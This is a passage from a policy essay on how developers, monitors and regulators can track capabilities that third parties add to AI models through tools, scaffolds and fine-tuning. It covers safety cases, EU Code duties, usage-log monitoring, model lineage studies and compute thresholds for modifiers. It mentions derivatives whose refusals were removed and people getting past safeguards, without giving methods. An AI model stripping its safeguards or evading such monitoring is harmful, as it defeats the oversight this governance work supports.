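From the triggers described so far, a developer knows when to look again, but not which part of its reasoning has failed. A safety case can help locate that part. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim might be that a model does not significantly help anyone carry out a major cyberattack. Narrower claims support it, and test results or other evidence support those claims.

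In most industries, engineers write a safety case before a system goes into service and rarely revise it afterwards. Cârlan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, propose a way to keep one up to date, using methods from the self-driving car industry. The developer links claims in the safety case to indicators it can measure while the system is in use. If an indicator passes a set limit, the developer knows which claim is in doubt and can trace the other claims that depend on it. Software does part of this work, and people decide how to repair the safety case. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the method on a template safety case for cyberattack capabilities.

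In the software example, the developer's main claim would be that the model cannot reliably complete the migration. One supporting claim would be that the model gets a single attempt at each change. As an indicator, the developer could track the share of coding sessions in which a user sends back an error report and the model tries again. Suppose the developer sets the limit at 1 percent and the figure reaches 20 percent in the first week. The supporting claim has failed, so the main claim now lacks support. The developer also knows to add a retry loop to the next test.

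The method would make the EU Code's duties easier to apply. A signatory could attach an indicator to each condition it lists under Measure 7.2, and would then have a definite reason to update its report when an indicator passed its limit. Google already uses safety cases, but requires them only for models that have reached a critical capability level. Models that tested below that level have no safety case to update, even though composition is most likely to invalidate their assessments.

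An indicator can only track an assumption that somebody has written down. If the developer never thought about retry loops, it would not have measured repeated attempts. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the quality of the original argument still matters most, especially for the most severe risks.

### A model connected to laboratory software

Suppose a developer releases a hosted model in January. The developer's testers had asked the model to plan experiments and answer questions about laboratory methods, but had not connected it to any equipment. They concluded that it was below the threshold for biological weapons. In April, a biotechnology company connects the model to its laboratory software, which schedules experiments, controls liquid-handling robots and returns the measurements. The model can now run an experiment, read the result and adjust the next one, even though its weights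 have not changed since January.

| Text | Must anyone retest because of the connection? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Yes, the developer, if it knows of the connection and has reason to think it materially undermines the safety justification | New tools and new integrations can be grounds, whoever adds them |
| OpenAI | Yes, on the same conditions, for models under the AI Act | The general duty applies, though the example names only OpenAI's systems |
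| Google | No express duty | There is no new version of the model |
| Anthropic | No, but the next Risk Report must cover the model | The schedule does not depend on integrations |
| California Legislature, SB 53 | No | The developer has not deployed a modified version |
| New York State Senate, RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | The developer has not deployed a modified version |

Even under the Code, the answer depends on what the developer did before January. If it had listed a connection to automated laboratory equipment among the conditions that would end its justification, it would have clear grounds for an update. If its testers had already assumed such a connection and still found the risk acceptable, the company's work would change nothing and no retest would be due. The case described here is harder because the developer neither tested the connection nor ruled it out, so it would have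 to judge whether robots and measurements materially help someone trying to build a weapon. They plausibly do, since hands-on laboratory work is one of the obstacles a novice faces.

The retest would also take time. If the developer learns of the connection in May and spends the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most evaluations, it will have results in June. Measure 7.6 does not require it to suspend the service in the meantime. If the model is still among the developer's most capable, the calendar rule would have required an updated report in July anyway, so the trigger brings the results forward by only a few weeks. If the developer had made the connection in January, the trigger would have brought them forward by several months.

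None of these texts requires the biotechnology company to do anything, although it knew about the connection before anyone else. The Code applies to providers of models, and the state laws apply to those who train them. Closing this gap would require rules that bind integrators.

### Changes nobody sees, and triggers that never stop

The most serious objection is that a developer cannot act on a change it does not know about. Under the Code, the deadline for an update starts only when the signatory becomes aware of the grounds for one, and signatories must keep records of integrations only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of them. As with foreseeable integrations, a developer that monitors less has fewer obligations, so the approach depends on how well the Code's required monitoring works. A calendar trigger only partly solves this problem. It guarantees a new test in July, but testers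 who do not know about the laboratory connection may repeat January's test and get the same result.

A developer that could see every change third parties made would have too much to test. If 5,000 companies build on a model and 1 percent of them make a material change each month, the developer has 50 possible reasons to reassess the model every month. It could not keep up if each one led to a separate round of full tests.

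Developers can reduce the number of reassessments by sorting changes by the threats they affect. Most new integrations, such as a customer-service assistant, are irrelevant to biological weapons. Developers can also assess similar integrations together, since one good test of a model connected to laboratory robots would cover many laboratories. The Code's two stages are also meant to help, by using cheap tests to decide when an expensive assessment is worthwhile.

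But a quick test of the model alone cannot detect most composition, because the weights are the same and the scores will be about the same. The Code exempts its lighter-touch evaluations from the elicitation standard that applies to full ones, so they need not include the tools and scaffolds that integrators use. Google's checks have a similar weakness, because connecting a model to a laboratory does not change its size, modality or general benchmark scores. A screening test for composition has to include the new component. A developer could keep a few standard setups ready for each threat scenario, such as a simulated laboratory or a practice network, and add to them when integrators find something new. This would take more work than an automated benchmark but much less than a full assessment of every product.

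A developer has fewer ways to act on a retest when a model's weights are open. Under the Code's Measure 4.2, signatories are to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary when its risks are no longer acceptable. A developer can do this with a hosted model, but with an open-weight model it can only stop offering the download. The Code's monitoring period also ends when the developer retires the model from the market, while downloaded copies may stay in use for years.

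Retesting an open-weight model can still help the people who defend likely targets know what to expect, and it can improve the next release decision. If the testers allowed for a 12-point gain and outsiders achieved 25, the developer should know that before it sets the margin for its next open model.

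## The case for monitoring what is built

A developer has to look at what outsiders built to learn that they gained 25 points instead of 12. Supporters of ecosystem monitoring think this is the only reliable way to learn about composed capability, because nobody can list the combinations in advance. If an integrator can choose two models from 20 and three tools from 50, there are 190 pairs of models and 19,600 sets of tools, which make about 3.7 million possible systems, not counting variations in scaffolding or fine-tuning. A developer that tested a thousand a day would need about ten years to test them all.

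Even if only the strongest system for each threat matters, as defenders of margins would argue, testers still have to find it, and any of the 300 outside teams in the earlier example might find it first. A monitor only has to notice when a team succeeds, not predict which one will. Monitoring what people build also narrows the search, because most of the 3.7 million possible systems are useless and nobody will ever build them.

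Some patterns appear only in what third parties build from a model. For example, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Margins and triggers also depend on this outside evidence.

### Usage logs and the privacy of customers

For a hosted model, the developer's logs are the most direct evidence of what third parties build. An integrator usually has to describe each tool in its requests before the model can call it, so the developer can see a new tool in the logs on the day the integrator adds it. The logs do not show what the integrator does with the model's answers, and a customer's contract may bar the developer from keeping that customer's requests at all.

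Requests also contain source code, medical questions and trade secrets. Software can protect this information by summarising each session, removing identifying details, grouping similar sessions and showing staff only groups of, say, 1,000 accounts or more. Staff could then see that use of the model for laboratory automation had tripled without reading about anyone's experiments. But this method would miss the first integrator to build a dangerous system, because a single integrator would fall below the minimum group size.

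Finding rare cases requires software that flags individual accounts, but even accurate software can flag many more harmless accounts than dangerous ones. If 100 accounts in a million are used to build something dangerous, and the software catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will flag 99 dangerous accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to look into the private work of about a hundred innocent customers for each real case.

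A cloud partner may see more of a composed system than any developer does. If an integrator rents its servers from the firm that hosts its models, that firm may have records of two rival models, as well as the test runner and the database that connects them. These records mostly cover which services ran and for how long, not what they were for. The partner also has little reason to investigate, because the thresholds belong to the developer and the customer expects to be left alone.

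### Family trees with missing entries

Developers receive no logs from open-weight models, but many people who modify these models publish the results. Most use Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, where uploaders can state which model theirs is derived from and how they made it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to study family trees in a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had a family of 147 models over five generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7 percent of downloads to models modified at least twice, so monitoring only the first generation of derivatives would miss some widely used models.

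Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had left more than half of the entries for licence and method of modification blank. They trained software to predict the missing entries from the tags on each model's page and from its configuration file, which holds the settings needed to run it. With the predictions filled in, they could trace 131,788 chains of modification, up from 31,795. Some predictions will be wrong, but a monitor that relied on uploaders' entries would apparently miss about three-quarters of these chains.

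A monitor can't determine what a model can do from its ancestry alone. The monitor also needs documentation or a test, and the documentation is poor. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) collected 2,688 fine-tuned versions and adapters of four small open-weight models in January 2026. It searched their documentation pages for keywords about training and safety, then used a language model to judge the 1,298 pages that matched.

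| What the page documents | Derivatives | Share of all 2,688 |
|---|---|---|
| How the modifier trained the model | 1,060 | 39 percent |
| The training data | 362 | 13 percent |
| Anything about safety | 147 | 5 percent |

By this count, about three in five derivatives have no usable description of how they were made. The keyword search may have discarded some informative pages, so the true documentation rates could be a little higher. The count may overstate safety documentation, though, because a page could qualify by announcing that its author had removed the model's refusals.

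A monitor could start with the models people use most. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found documentation pages for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, and safety-related fields for 376. Many of the safety sections were general disclaimers with no test results. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered a broader set of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The study's software found a safety-risk assessment for just under 10 percent of them. It found no statement of intended use for any model, so it probably missed some of what the pages contain.

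Those 97,940 models are about 3 percent of the 2.9 million in Erfan and colleagues' snapshot. Checking only them would save a lot of work but could miss an obscure model, and an attacker needs just one copy.

### Scaffolds, applications and leaderboards

Family trees track weights, so they miss integrators who add tools, scaffolds or computing time to an unmodified model. Public software code fills part of this gap. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives a method for tracing a flagged model through the code that refers to it, the packages that redistribute that code, fine-tuned versions and deployed applications. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a keyword search to find 1,643 GitHub projects that integrate, recommend or default to a model without its original safeguards.

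Leaderboards that rank whole systems track scaffolds directly. If ten entries use the same model with different scaffolds, the spread in their scores shows how much the choice of scaffold matters on that task, and the date of each new top score shows when performance improved. But people enter leaderboards to show off harmless skills, and someone planning an attack has no reason to enter one. A leaderboard for software repair is also weak evidence about what systems can do in biology.

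### Incident reports and government tests

Incident reports can reveal combinations that nobody thought to look for, because they start with what happened and trace it back to the system that caused it. They also come later than any other warning a monitor can get, since they follow harm or a near miss.

Measure 9.1 of the EU Code requires signatories to review police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell integrators and users about any direct channels for reporting incidents. Signatories must send the AI Office an initial report within two days if their model's involvement led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten for a death. Each deadline runs from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved. If an integrator uses three models and cannot tell which one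 caused an incident, all three developers may remain unaware of it.

Government institutes can test models before anything goes wrong. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The institutes' results appeared on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured whether a model could develop a complete attack from a known software flaw. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3's overall score was 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading US models.

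The result came quickly, six days after launch, and gave other governments and companies an independent measurement of a model they had not built. But it also came four days before the weights were due to be released, so it was in effect a second release-time assessment by a different tester. To monitor composition, the institutes would have to test the strongest fine-tuned versions and scaffolds they could find a few months later. The difference between that score and 32.2 percent would show how much outsiders had added.

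Two years earlier, in July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, had proposed regular monitoring. It recommended against restricting open weights for the time being, but wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence about their risks and be ready to act. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind NTIA's report. CAISI now does some of the testing that such a programme would need, but basic information about use is still missing. In November 2026 a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. It described much of this use as "hard to track" and included a set of recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

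### What the EU Code requires signatories to watch

Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's Code requires signatories to conduct "appropriate" monitoring once a model is on the market. It lists eleven example methods, including bug bounties, public leaderboards, privacy-preserving analysis of requests and answers, and searches of software repositories, known malware and social media for patterns of use. Signatories must take the list into account but can choose which methods to use. If they build systems on their own model, they must also monitor the model in those systems.

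The same measure requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, to the model's written reasoning. An evaluator could connect the version with the fewest safeguards to a simulated laboratory even if the developer had not thought of doing so. The signatory can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. The requirement does not apply to models that count as similarly safe to one already assessed, and free access does not cover the evaluators' salaries.

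The Code is weakest on integrations. Measure 10.1 requires a detailed description, which the AI Office can request, of how the model fits into AI systems and how the software components feed into one another. But the requirement covers only what the signatory already knows. A developer with 5,000 integrators might be able to describe a dozen large customers' systems, and the measure does not oblige it to ask the others. The developer could use its contracts to require them to report, but that would be a condition on integrators.

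### Which monitor would notice the laboratory?

In the laboratory example, the developer learned in May about a connection that a biotechnology company had made in April. Whether the developer would find out in practice depends on the source and the form of access.

| Source | If the model is hosted | If the weights are open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | Probably, because commands and measurements pass through the service | No |
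| Cloud partner's records | Only if the partner hosts the model or the laboratory software | At most, as rented computing time |
| Repositories | Only if the company publishes its code | Only if the company publishes its code or a modified model |
| Leaderboards | Only if the company enters one | Only if the company enters one |
| Incident reports | After something goes wrong | After something goes wrong |
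| Institute tests | Only if testers build a similar laboratory | Only if testers build a similar laboratory |

A company that builds on open weights, publishes nothing and has no accidents could go undetected indefinitely. Public monitoring is therefore better at finding methods that spread than at finding a single private system. It can still help with private systems if their builders copy published methods, because monitors who know the method can warn developers and likely targets without knowing who uses it.

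### Who would pay, and who would share

Under the Code, each signatory pays for its own monitoring and learns mainly about its own models, so when a system is built on two companies' models, each company has only part of the evidence. The Code's recitals encourage signatories to agree to share information about risks, but they do not create a body to combine that information.

A shared monitor could be an industry association, a repository such as Hugging Face or a public institute. An industry association would have the easiest access to company logs, but its members would be paying to find problems that oblige them to run expensive tests. A repository already has records of which models were built from which, but it has no data on hosted use. A public institute funded by a levy on developers seems the best fit, because every company benefits from the warnings but would prefer that its rivals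 pay for them. The institute would still need legal authority to see private records, and it could not easily collect the levy from foreign developers whose weights people have already downloaded.

In 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development. They called for a dedicated foresight unit and supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

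Companies also have commercial reasons not to disclose what their systems contain. Cesarano and Monperrus point to trade secrets, restrictive data licences and fear of liability. They suggest signed statements that confirm particular facts about a component, such as which model it descends from, without revealing the rest. They expect that regulators or contracts would eventually have to require some of these disclosures.

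### When several models contribute

Even a monitor with full access to a system may struggle to tell which part made it dangerous. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a document-search system whose answers get worse over two weeks, during which its index, output filter and system prompt all change. Ordinary records of speed and errors look normal and do not identify the cause. They propose labeling every answer with the exact version of each component that produced it. These labels would also help a monitor trace a gain in capability.

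Labels do not determine how much each model contributed. Suppose one model finishes the software migration 12 percent of the time, and adding a second model that reviews its code raises this to 82 percent. The reviewer cannot do the migration alone. Removing the reviewer lowers the success rate by 70 points and removing the first model lowers it by 82, so the two contributions add up to 152 points, although the pair succeeds only 82 percent of the time. Neither developer could state a share of the result that the other would have to accept. A monitor can still report that the pair is dangerous and warn both companies, but a rule that assigns duties according to each model's contribution would be hard to apply.

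### How long a warning takes

Detection delay is the time from the first working combination to a response. It has four parts:

time until a trace appears + time until someone notices + time to confirm + time to respond

Suppose an integrator publishes a dangerous scaffold 30 days after first getting it to work. A monitor that searches public code once a month finds it 15 days later on average. Testers take 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, to confirm what it can do. The developer then needs a week to change its safeguards, so the change comes 80 days after the scaffold first worked.

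Searching every week would cut only 11 or 12 days from the total, but those days matter if the method is spreading. If the number of users starts at one and doubles every two weeks after publication, there would be about twelve by the time the developer responds with monthly searches, and about seven with weekly searches. The developer of a hosted model could also use its logs to cut most of the first 30 days, if staff knew what to look for. That first part of the delay has no upper limit for a private system built on open weights.

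The tolerable delay depends on the harm. A warning after 80 days can still prevent most of the damage from a fraud scheme that needs thousands of small successes. With a biological weapon, an attacker may need only the first working system.

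## The case for conditions on those who build on the model

The integrator knows about a new system before anyone else. In the last example, the developer changed its safeguards 80 days after a dangerous scaffold first worked. If the integrator had been required to test the scaffold before using or publishing it, the test would have come at the start of those 80 days.

Most of the case for placing duties on integrators rests on this head start. Unlike a developer or a monitor, an integrator has a single system to consider, knows what went into it and can run it. It can also remove a tool or turn a customer away, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. The integrator also earns the money from the combination, so it seems fair for the integrator to pay for the test.

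The European Commission has accepted part of this argument. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) move some duties to firms that heavily retrain another company's model, partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how the change will affect the risk. The same reasoning applies to elaborate scaffolds, although the Commission did not extend it to them.

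Some integrators are already very good at testing what they build. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trains its own model in the same scaffold that its customers use, with equivalent tools. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company tests the result on problems from large software projects, including its own. An outside tester would struggle to get that close to the finished product. But these tests measure how well the system does software work, which Cursor has a strong commercial reason to know. Companies have much less reason to test how well the same system breaks into servers, and supporters of regulation want to give them a reason to do so.

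### What a contract can require

Developers can bind integrators without any new law, through the terms that customers accept. Six kinds of condition are common or plausible.

| Condition | What it asks of the integrator | Does it concern composed capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Avoid listed uses, such as weapons work | Rarely, because it forbids a use whatever the system can do |
| Identity check | Prove who it is | No |
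| Limit on modification | Stay under a cap on fine-tuning and leave safeguards intact | Yes, for changes to the model |
| Report of modifications | Tell the developer what it has added | Yes |
| Audit right | Let the developer or an outsider test the system | Yes |
| Tiered access | Qualify before using restricted capabilities | Only if the developer also asks what the integrator will build |

Developers already use several of these. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that many developers say they monitor customers for breaches of their terms, limit fine-tuning and forbid bypassing safety features. These terms mostly protect the model's safeguards and rule out bad uses. They would do nothing about the biotechnology company that connected a model to its laboratory, because it had a legitimate purpose, would have passed any identity check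 and left the safeguards alone. Only a duty to report or an audit would have alerted the developer to the connection in April.

A general duty to report every change would overwhelm the developer with notices about customer-service assistants. Williams and colleagues make a narrower suggestion that a developer specify "safe parameters" in its licence and state when a modification falls outside the margins it tested with. In the laboratory case, the contract could state that the developer's tests had not covered automated laboratory equipment and require customers to give notice before connecting any. A developer that follows the EU Code has already listed most of these conditions for the AI Office under Measure 7.2. A contract could also give the list to the people who will be the first to know when a condition fails.

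But many integrators have no direct contract with the developer. Cursor built its model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, which it accessed through Fireworks, a hosting company. Moonshot called this "an authorized commercial partnership" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). In a chain like this, each company has to pass the terms on to the next and care whether the next keeps them.

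### Vetted customers

Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced tiered access to cyber capabilities in 2026. In April, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking ability, only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI lets verified defenders use cyber capabilities that it restricts for other customers.

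Both companies mainly vet the customer and the purpose. This suits a model that is dangerous on its own, where the main worry is that the wrong person will use it. It is weaker protection against composition, because a bank that has passed every check could give the model new tools and a large computing budget and build a system far more capable than anything the developer tested, while still using it only for defence. If someone then stole the system or copied the method, the vetting would no longer help.

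Vetted access does limit how many parties build on the model, though. A developer with 50 vetted partners can ask each one what it has built and test the most worrying systems itself, which it couldn't do with 5,000 ordinary customers. Anthropic's policy also has an officer review major deployment partnerships. That review happens before the partner has finished building, when it is still easy to ask for a test or write one into the contract. It would miss small customers, including any that build something remarkable.

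### Licences on open weights

Contracts work best on hosted models because the developer can cut off a customer that breaks them. With open weights, the developer has only a licence, and to enforce it the developer has to discover a breach, identify the person responsible and go to court, possibly in another country. A licence won't deter someone who intends to commit a serious crime.

EU rules also limit what an open licence can contain. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the AI Act's paperwork, but only if anyone can modify the model freely. The Commission's guidelines allow safety terms that reasonably restrict use in fields where that use would pose a significant risk. A developer whose licence required people to report their modifications or submit to an audit would probably lose its exemption. Developers can therefore use an open licence to forbid bad uses much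 more easily than to get information about composed capability.

This matters less for the most capable models. The exemption does not cover models the Act classes as having systemic risk, so their developers cannot lose it by adding stricter terms. They may still lose users to a rival with a simpler licence.

Even a poorly enforced licence can influence established companies, which have lawyers and reputations. If a reporting condition led some of them to test a new scaffold before publishing it, it would do some good even without stopping any criminals.

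### The one-third rule

Law can bind people who never signed a contract. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the AI Act leaves open who is responsible for a model after someone else modifies it. The Commission tried to fill this gap in its guidelines by treating a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

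The Commission uses training compute as an indicator of significant change. It counts compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A modifier exceeds the threshold if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fallback threshold applies. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission generally begins to treat a model as general-purpose.

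Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and does not have systemic risk. The threshold is then 10^24 FLOP if the modifier knows that figure, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it has to use the fallback.

| Change | Compute used | Share of the original | If the original figure is known | If it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 10^23 | 3 percent | Below the line | Above the line |
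| Heavy retraining | 2 × 10^24 | 67 percent | Above | Above |
| Scaffold with tools | 0 | 0 | Below | Below |

Whether a fine-tune crosses the threshold depends on what the modifier knows about the base model. The fallback threshold is 30 times lower than the actual one, so a firm that cannot find out how its base model was trained may face more obligations than one that can. The original developer can resolve this for all its customers by publishing a single number.

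It takes a lot of training to cross the line when the figure is known. The Commission gives a common approximation for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model learns from. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as in the table. A modifier that retrains all the parameters would need more than 3.3 trillion tokens to reach a third of that. Davidson and colleagues put typical fine-tuning at under 1 percent of the original training compute, which would be at least 33 times below the one-third threshold. The Commission intends few modifiers to reach the threshold, and its *General FAQ* describes them as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

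Several firms that modify a model one after another could also each stay below the line. If each of three firms added 30 percent to the compute used so far, the final model would have taken more than twice the compute of the original (1.3^3 ≈ 2.2). None of the firms would have crossed the line if each measured the compute it added against the model it started from.

Even a modifier that crosses the line does not always have to test the model for safety. The heavy retraining in the table brings the total to 5 × 10^24, which is below the level for systemic risk. The modifier would have to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data, but it would not have to check whether the model had become better at designing weapons. A modifier above the line automatically takes on the duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks only when the original model has systemic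 risk.

The bottom row of the table is the biggest problem for anyone who wants the rule to cover composition. Neither the test runner in the software example nor the laboratory connection used any training compute. Compute is only an indicator, so the Commission could still act on a small fine-tune that had a large effect. Acting on a scaffold would be much harder, because the Commission's test concerns changes to the model and a scaffold doesn't change the model.

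The builder of a scaffold may have duties under a different part of the Act, which covers AI systems in high-risk uses. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, explains that a third party whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its provider. Those duties depend on the system's purpose, which CERRE warns can be hard to determine for general-purpose and agentic systems.

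### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

At least one well-known integrator, Cursor, appears to be far above the one-third line. When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that it had started from Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, after users found references to Kimi and asked about them, a Cursor vice-president said about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. By that account, Cursor would have used about three times as much compute as went into the base.

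Cursor went further with the next version, Composer 2.5, which also started from Kimi K2.5. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor put 85 percent of the model's compute into additional training. The ratio of additional to original compute is therefore 85 to 15, or about 5.7, which is 17 times the Commission's threshold.

Cursor may not count compute the way the Commission does. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, and part of Cursor's training consisted of having the model attempt long coding tasks. But even if only 6 percent of Cursor's own compute qualified, that would still be more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

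Composer 2.5 might also count as a model with systemic risk. For this classification, the compute used to train existing weights counts toward the total for a model built from them. If Kimi K2.5 took more than 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that was 15 percent of Composer 2.5's total, the total was more than 10^25 FLOP.

Cursor's legal position also depends on how it offers the model in the EU, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. Whatever its legal status, Cursor did most of the training behind a model it sells under its own name. A rule that applied only to Moonshot would leave most of that training unexamined. Cursor also has the staff and computing power to run a serious safety test, so the usual worry about burdening small firms hardly applies to it.

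### Measuring changed behaviour

Regulators use compute as a proxy for whether a modified model behaves differently. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published an outside study of how to measure this directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing the model before and after the change and treating it as new if the difference is large enough.

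Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer a method that scores the original and modified models in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences, ignoring their direction. If the original scores 3, 3, 4 and 2, and the modified model scores 4, 3, 5 and 2, the distance between them is 2. A regulator would treat the modified model as new if the distance exceeded a threshold, which they leave to policymakers to set.

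This method suits the AI Act, which defines general-purpose models by the range of things they can do. It suits capability thresholds less well, because they concern a few dangerous abilities. A firm could fine-tune a model on virus research and make it much more useful to a weapon-maker, while its four broad scores barely changed. The method also treats losses like gains, so a model that got 2 points worse would count as just as new as one that got 2 points better.

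The second method compares the two models' answers question by question and corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the original model and the modified one each get 80 percent of a set of four-option questions right. Two unrelated models with those scores would choose the same option about 65 percent of the time. If these two agree on 90 percent of the questions, their similarity is 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. A regulator could choose questions from a dangerous field, so this method can detect the narrow changes that the first one misses. Disagreement alone doesn't measure whether the modified model got better or worse, so someone would also have to look at the scores.

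Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that testing every modified model would be a burden, and they consider simpler indicators such as compute, cost and the amount of data. But they argue that regulators need experiments to show how well each one predicts a change in behaviour. The Commission set its threshold at a third of the original model's training compute because it expects a model modified with that much compute to change significantly. It may well be right about models above the threshold, but nearly all modifiers fall below it, and it is harder to know how many of their models also change significantly.

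This approach doesn't cover scaffolds either, at least as the study presents it. Pacchiardi and colleagues class scaffolding and tool use as techniques that may improve performance without modifying the model. A regulator could still use their arithmetic by testing the model with and without its tools and treating a large enough difference as a reason for a safety assessment. The law would have to give duties to whoever attached the tools.

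### California's covered model derivatives

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have counted scaffolds. It would have applied to very large models and their "covered model derivatives", which included plain copies, copies with limited fine-tuning and copies combined with other software. A model connected to a test runner or to laboratory robots would have been a derivative.

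However, the bill left most of the responsibility with the original developer, who had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An integrator became a developer only if it fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill therefore covered almost every kind of composition but placed the duty on the party least able to see what others built. The Commission's guidelines, by contrast, place duties on the party that made the change but do not cover most changes.

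### When to regulate integrators directly

Williams and colleagues would place duties on an integrator only if two conditions hold. First, the integrator has made, or is likely enough to have made, a change that raises risk to an unacceptable level. Second, adding these duties to the original developer's would meaningfully reduce that risk. Their definition of a modification includes scaffolding, so it covers most kinds of composition.

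They sketch a way to identify which integrators should have obligations. If the original model is not already regulated, the integrator has none. If it is, the integrator is in scope if it knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or has other reasons to believe its change could have created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might be a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks from a high-risk field, or heavy use of compute.

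An integrator covered by these conditions would register with a public authority and describe what it had changed and why. It would then have to show either that the change did not raise the risk too much or that it had dealt with the risk, for example by adding safeguards or using the model only in a restricted environment.

This scheme handles the earlier cases better than a compute threshold alone. It would cover a firm that fine-tuned a regulated model to remove its refusals, however little compute that took. It would probably not cover the company that automated software migrations, unless its system also became much better at something like cyberattacks. The biotechnology company's obligations would depend largely on whether the developer had warned customers about laboratory equipment. If so, the company would have to register in April. Otherwise, it would have to recognise the danger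 itself.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start with voluntary guidance, then require original developers to account for likely modifications, and impose direct duties on some integrators only later, if modified models cause enough harm. They found surprisingly few verified examples of such harm, perhaps because it is difficult to prove that a modification was the cause.

Waiting for harm is a poor plan for the threats that capability thresholds address, because the first clear case could be a catastrophe. Near misses, or government tests of modified models, would give lawmakers a better signal of when to act. A register could also start before any harm occurs, since it costs little and would show how many integrators are working near a threshold.

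The same objection applies to relying on the courts. Anyone whose carelessness injures others may have to pay damages, and courts can apply that principle to integrators without new legislation. But a victim would have to prove which company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult when several models and tools contributed. Damages also come too late to prevent the harm, and few integrators could pay for a catastrophe.

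### Small firms, missing skills and powerful developers

A proper assessment costs a small firm as much as a large one. If it costs $50,000, it takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a firm that earns $50 million and 10 percent of the revenue of one that earns $500,000. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023, according to figures that Williams and colleagues collected. If all of them had to pay for an assessment, many would give up or ignore the rule, and no regulator could check them all.

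A narrow rule avoids most of this. If 1 percent of 18,000 integrators worked near a dangerous capability, 180 would need an assessment. Many of those could rely on the original developer's work by showing that their system stays within the limits the developer tested. The rest are building things like automated laboratories and hacking tools, and it seems reasonable to expect them to budget for safety.

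Lack of skill is a more serious problem than cost. Few people know how to test for dangerous capabilities, and Williams and colleagues worry that spreading the work over many firms would lower its quality. Integrators also lack the low-refusal version of the model that OpenAI's testers use, so refusals would interfere with their tests. An integrator could then in good faith report a low score for a system that is dangerous once someone gets past its safeguards.

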